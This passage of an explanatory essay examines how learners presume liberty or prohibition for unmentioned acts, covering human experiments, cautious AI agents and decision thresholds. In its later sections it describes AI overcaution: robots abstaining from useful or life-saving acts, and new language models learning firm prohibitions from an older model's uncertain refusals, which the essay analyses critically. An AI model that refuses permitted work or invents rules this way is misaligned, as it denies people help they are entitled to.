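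The presumption may also weaken as the possible harm grows. States had long treated the freedom to emit greenhouse gases on their own territory as part of their sovereignty. Jahn and Suchantke, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, read the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion as requiring states to justify their use of that freedom.

### Natural liberty

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, defend a presumption of freedom in everyday morality. Under this principle, which they call natural liberty, people may do whatever no rule forbids. The opposite principle, residual prohibition, forbids whatever no rule permits. Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open and changing societies, whose members constantly meet situations that no rule anticipates. Under residual prohibition, somebody would have to approve each new activity before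 anyone could find out whether it was useful.

In 2021, Cuba's government replaced its list of 127 permitted kinds of private work with a list of 124 that remained wholly or partly closed to people. This opened many occupations that no official had thought of listing.

Some philosophers, including Rainer Forst, object that this starting point unfairly favours liberty. They hold that a claim to be free to act needs justification just as much as a claim of equality or justice does. The argument is also weaker for new pathogens than for new trades, because experimenting is a better way to learn when people can reverse their mistakes.

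### What people assume about untaught cases

Gaus and Nichols also tested which presumption people adopt. They taught online volunteers some rules of an invented system, then asked about an act the rules did not mention. In one story, they asked whether squeaky mice may enter the green barn.

In the first study, with 114 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to presume liberty. The answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ from chance, so only half of the expected pattern appeared. A second study, with 49 participants, had the same result. In a later study, with 93 participants, the two groups gave very different answers, and people who had learned both kinds of rule answered much more like the prohibition group than the permission group. In follow-up experiments, people were less inclined to presume liberty when the unmentioned act might do harm.

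Gaus and Nichols explain the pattern by what a helpful teacher would mention. A teacher who lists prohibitions would presumably have mentioned the green barn if it were closed to the mice. One participant wrote that if it were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". A teacher who lists permissions would have mentioned the barn if it were open.

This reasoning works only if somebody chose the examples in order to teach. The film of the estate shows only what residents did, and they were walking home, not teaching a robot, so they had no reason to show every permitted route. A learner that treats the film as a lesson will read it as a complete list of permissions and presume too many prohibitions.

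*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to how far a rule extends. Suppose a child hears five examples of wrongdoing, and in each one somebody damages something. The rule might forbid only causing damage, or it might also forbid failing to prevent it. If the wider rule covers twice as many kinds of case and the examples are a random sample, each example doubles the odds in favor of the narrower rule, so five examples multiply them by 32. The child can therefore reasonably conclude that failing to prevent damage is allowed, though nobody has said so.

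### Three-year-olds and a puppet

Young children sometimes presume a rule from a single example. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) reported in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* that children do this without being told that there is a right way to act. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) gave children even fewer cues that a rule applied.

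Researchers ran two experiments, each with 48 German three-year-olds split equally among three conditions. A child saw an adult do something pointless with two objects, such as pushing one along with the other. The adult either demonstrated the action to the child, did it deliberately without addressing the child, or did it by accident. Then a puppet got a similar result in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child protested. Each child had four trials. In the second experiment the objects were rubbish from a bin bag, so nothing suggested they had a proper use.

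| How the adult acted | Average protests in four trials, first experiment | Average protests in four trials, with rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| As a demonstration | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after the deliberate actions than after the accident. But protest was uncommon. Even after a deliberate action with rubbish, the children did not protest in about four out of five trials. Schmidt and colleagues also counted mild corrections as protest, such as telling the puppet that it "can" do it another way. A child may say this without believing there is a rule.

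Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests that children in such experiments may be reacting to something unfamiliar instead of inferring a norm. The accident condition is some evidence against this, because the puppet's action was just as unfamiliar there. But children may have paid less attention to an accident, so her reading is still possible.

These children watched an adult act, so the results do not show how they would interpret an abstention. The results do suggest that some people treat one way of doing things as the only permitted way, which is close to residual prohibition. Three-year-olds also protest when others break rules the children made up themselves, though less often than five-year-olds do.

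### Machines that avoid the unfamiliar

Engineers have built the cautious presumption into learning programs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised version. Their agent works roughly as follows:

1. It keeps many models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities as it learns.
2. It sets aside the least probable models and keeps enough of the others to reach a chosen total probability. A higher total makes it more cautious.
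3. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of the remaining models predicts.
4. If its best plan looks poor by that standard, it can let a human mentor decide.

The agent avoids an act that nobody has tried because it could turn out terribly in at least one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that at least one of the agent's models is accurate, and no real computer could run the full calculation.

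Practical methods use simpler forms of pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) learns from a fixed set of recordings and lowers its estimates of the value of actions that the recordings do not contain. A robot trained this way stays off the lawn because it has no reliable estimate of what crossing would bring, not because its program represents the lawn as forbidden.

Companies that train language models often add a penalty for straying from the behaviour of an earlier version, which has learned to predict human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show a weakness in this penalty. In an unfamiliar situation, where human behaviour is hard to predict, the earlier version has to give some probability to many acts, including ones a person would never choose. The penalty for those acts may then be small when caution matters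 most. They propose allowing only what the person might well do, so that uncertainty counts against an act.

Caution prevents useful acts, as the imaginary walls did for Kim and colleagues' maze robot. A delivery robot that uses only recorded routes can't make its deliveries the first time the path is closed for repairs. Refusing to act can also be unsafe. If a resident has collapsed on the grass, a robot carrying a defibrillator does harm by staying on the path.

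### Why a two percent chance can be enough

Which presumption is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that there is a rule, *H* the net harm of breaking it, and *B* the benefit lost by abstaining when there is none. The robot should keep off if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

With a harm of 50 and a benefit of 1, the break-even point is 1/51, or just under 2 percent.

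| Harm of breaking a rule | Benefit of the act | Abstain if the chance of a rule is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 200 | 80% |

The last row might describe a parcel of urgently needed medicine. The first row matches the standard Mattei-Gentili proposes, under which a court recognises a rule only when it is more likely than not to exist, in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Jahn and Suchantke's reading of the climate opinion fits the rows where the harm is much larger.

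Evidence still matters under either presumption. Suppose the company starts with a 1 percent chance that there is a rule, and the alternative is that residents are indifferent and stay off 98 percent of the time. Twenty abstentions raise the chance of a rule to 1.5 percent. If breaking a rule would do 50 units of harm and crossing would bring 1 unit of benefit, the robot may still cross. Two hundred abstentions raise the chance to about 36 percent, and the robot should keep off.

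The formula gives bad advice when somebody enters an enormous harm without evidence. If the harm of breaking a rule is a million times the benefit of the act, a one-in-a-million chance that the rule exists is enough to stop the act. A sceptic can invent any number of such rules, including ones that require the act. An engineer therefore needs some reason to take a rule seriously before including the harm of breaking it in the calculation.

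### Keeping off without believing in a rule

A robot that keeps off when it thinks there is only a 3 percent chance of a rule is acting as if the rule existed. Anyone watching can see that it keeps off, but not how unlikely it thinks the rule is.

Suppose a second robot learns by watching the first. It also starts by putting the chance of a rule at 3 percent, and it assumes that the first robot, like an indifferent resident, would cross on 2 percent of walks if there were no rule. After 200 abstentions, it puts the chance of a rule at 64 percent. A third robot that watches both of them for 200 walks each reaches 99 percent. None of the three has learned anything about the lawn, because the first robot would have kept off whether or not there was a rule. The correct likelihood ratio was therefore 1 throughout.

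When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put learners together without experienced agents, the learners reached useless rules in a similar way. A company that trains a new language model on an old model's answers runs the same risk, since the new model may learn a firm prohibition from cases where the old one declined only because it was uncertain.

The remedy is for the agent to record its reason for abstaining. If the first robot logs "kept off, 3 percent chance of a rule", the second can ignore the 200 walks and start from the 3 percent. Governments do something similar when they fear their conduct will count as an admission. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families of Iranians killed when one of its warships shot down an airliner in 1988, but called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning it accepted no legal duty to pay.

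### When asking pays

The robot has a third option, which is to ask somebody who knows. If the answer is certain to be right, asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss from the better of the other two options:

cost of asking < the smaller of p × H and (1 − p) × B

For a harm of 50 and a benefit of 1, this gives the following values.

| Chance of a rule | Expected loss from crossing | Expected loss from keeping off | Most that an answer is worth |
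|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An answer is worth most near the break-even point, where the robot is least sure what to do. For a single parcel it is never worth more than 1, so disturbing a busy caretaker may not be worthwhile. But one answer can apply to every later delivery, so over 500 parcels, an answer at a 2 percent chance is worth up to 490.

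Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that can make irreversible mistakes and can ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, the learner must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. If how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn, and the learner can apply an answer to similar situations, the fraction of the time it asks can fall towards zero. The robot should therefore ask about lawns in general, and why people avoid them, so that the answer also covers the next estate.

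The person the robot asks may also be presuming a rule. Suppose the caretaker says "keep off" whenever there is a rule, and half the time when there is none, to be safe. His "keep off" then raises a 2 percent chance of a rule only to about 4 percent, while a "go ahead" would rule one out. The robot should obey him for now, since 4 percent is still above the break-even point, and ask him which rule he has in mind.
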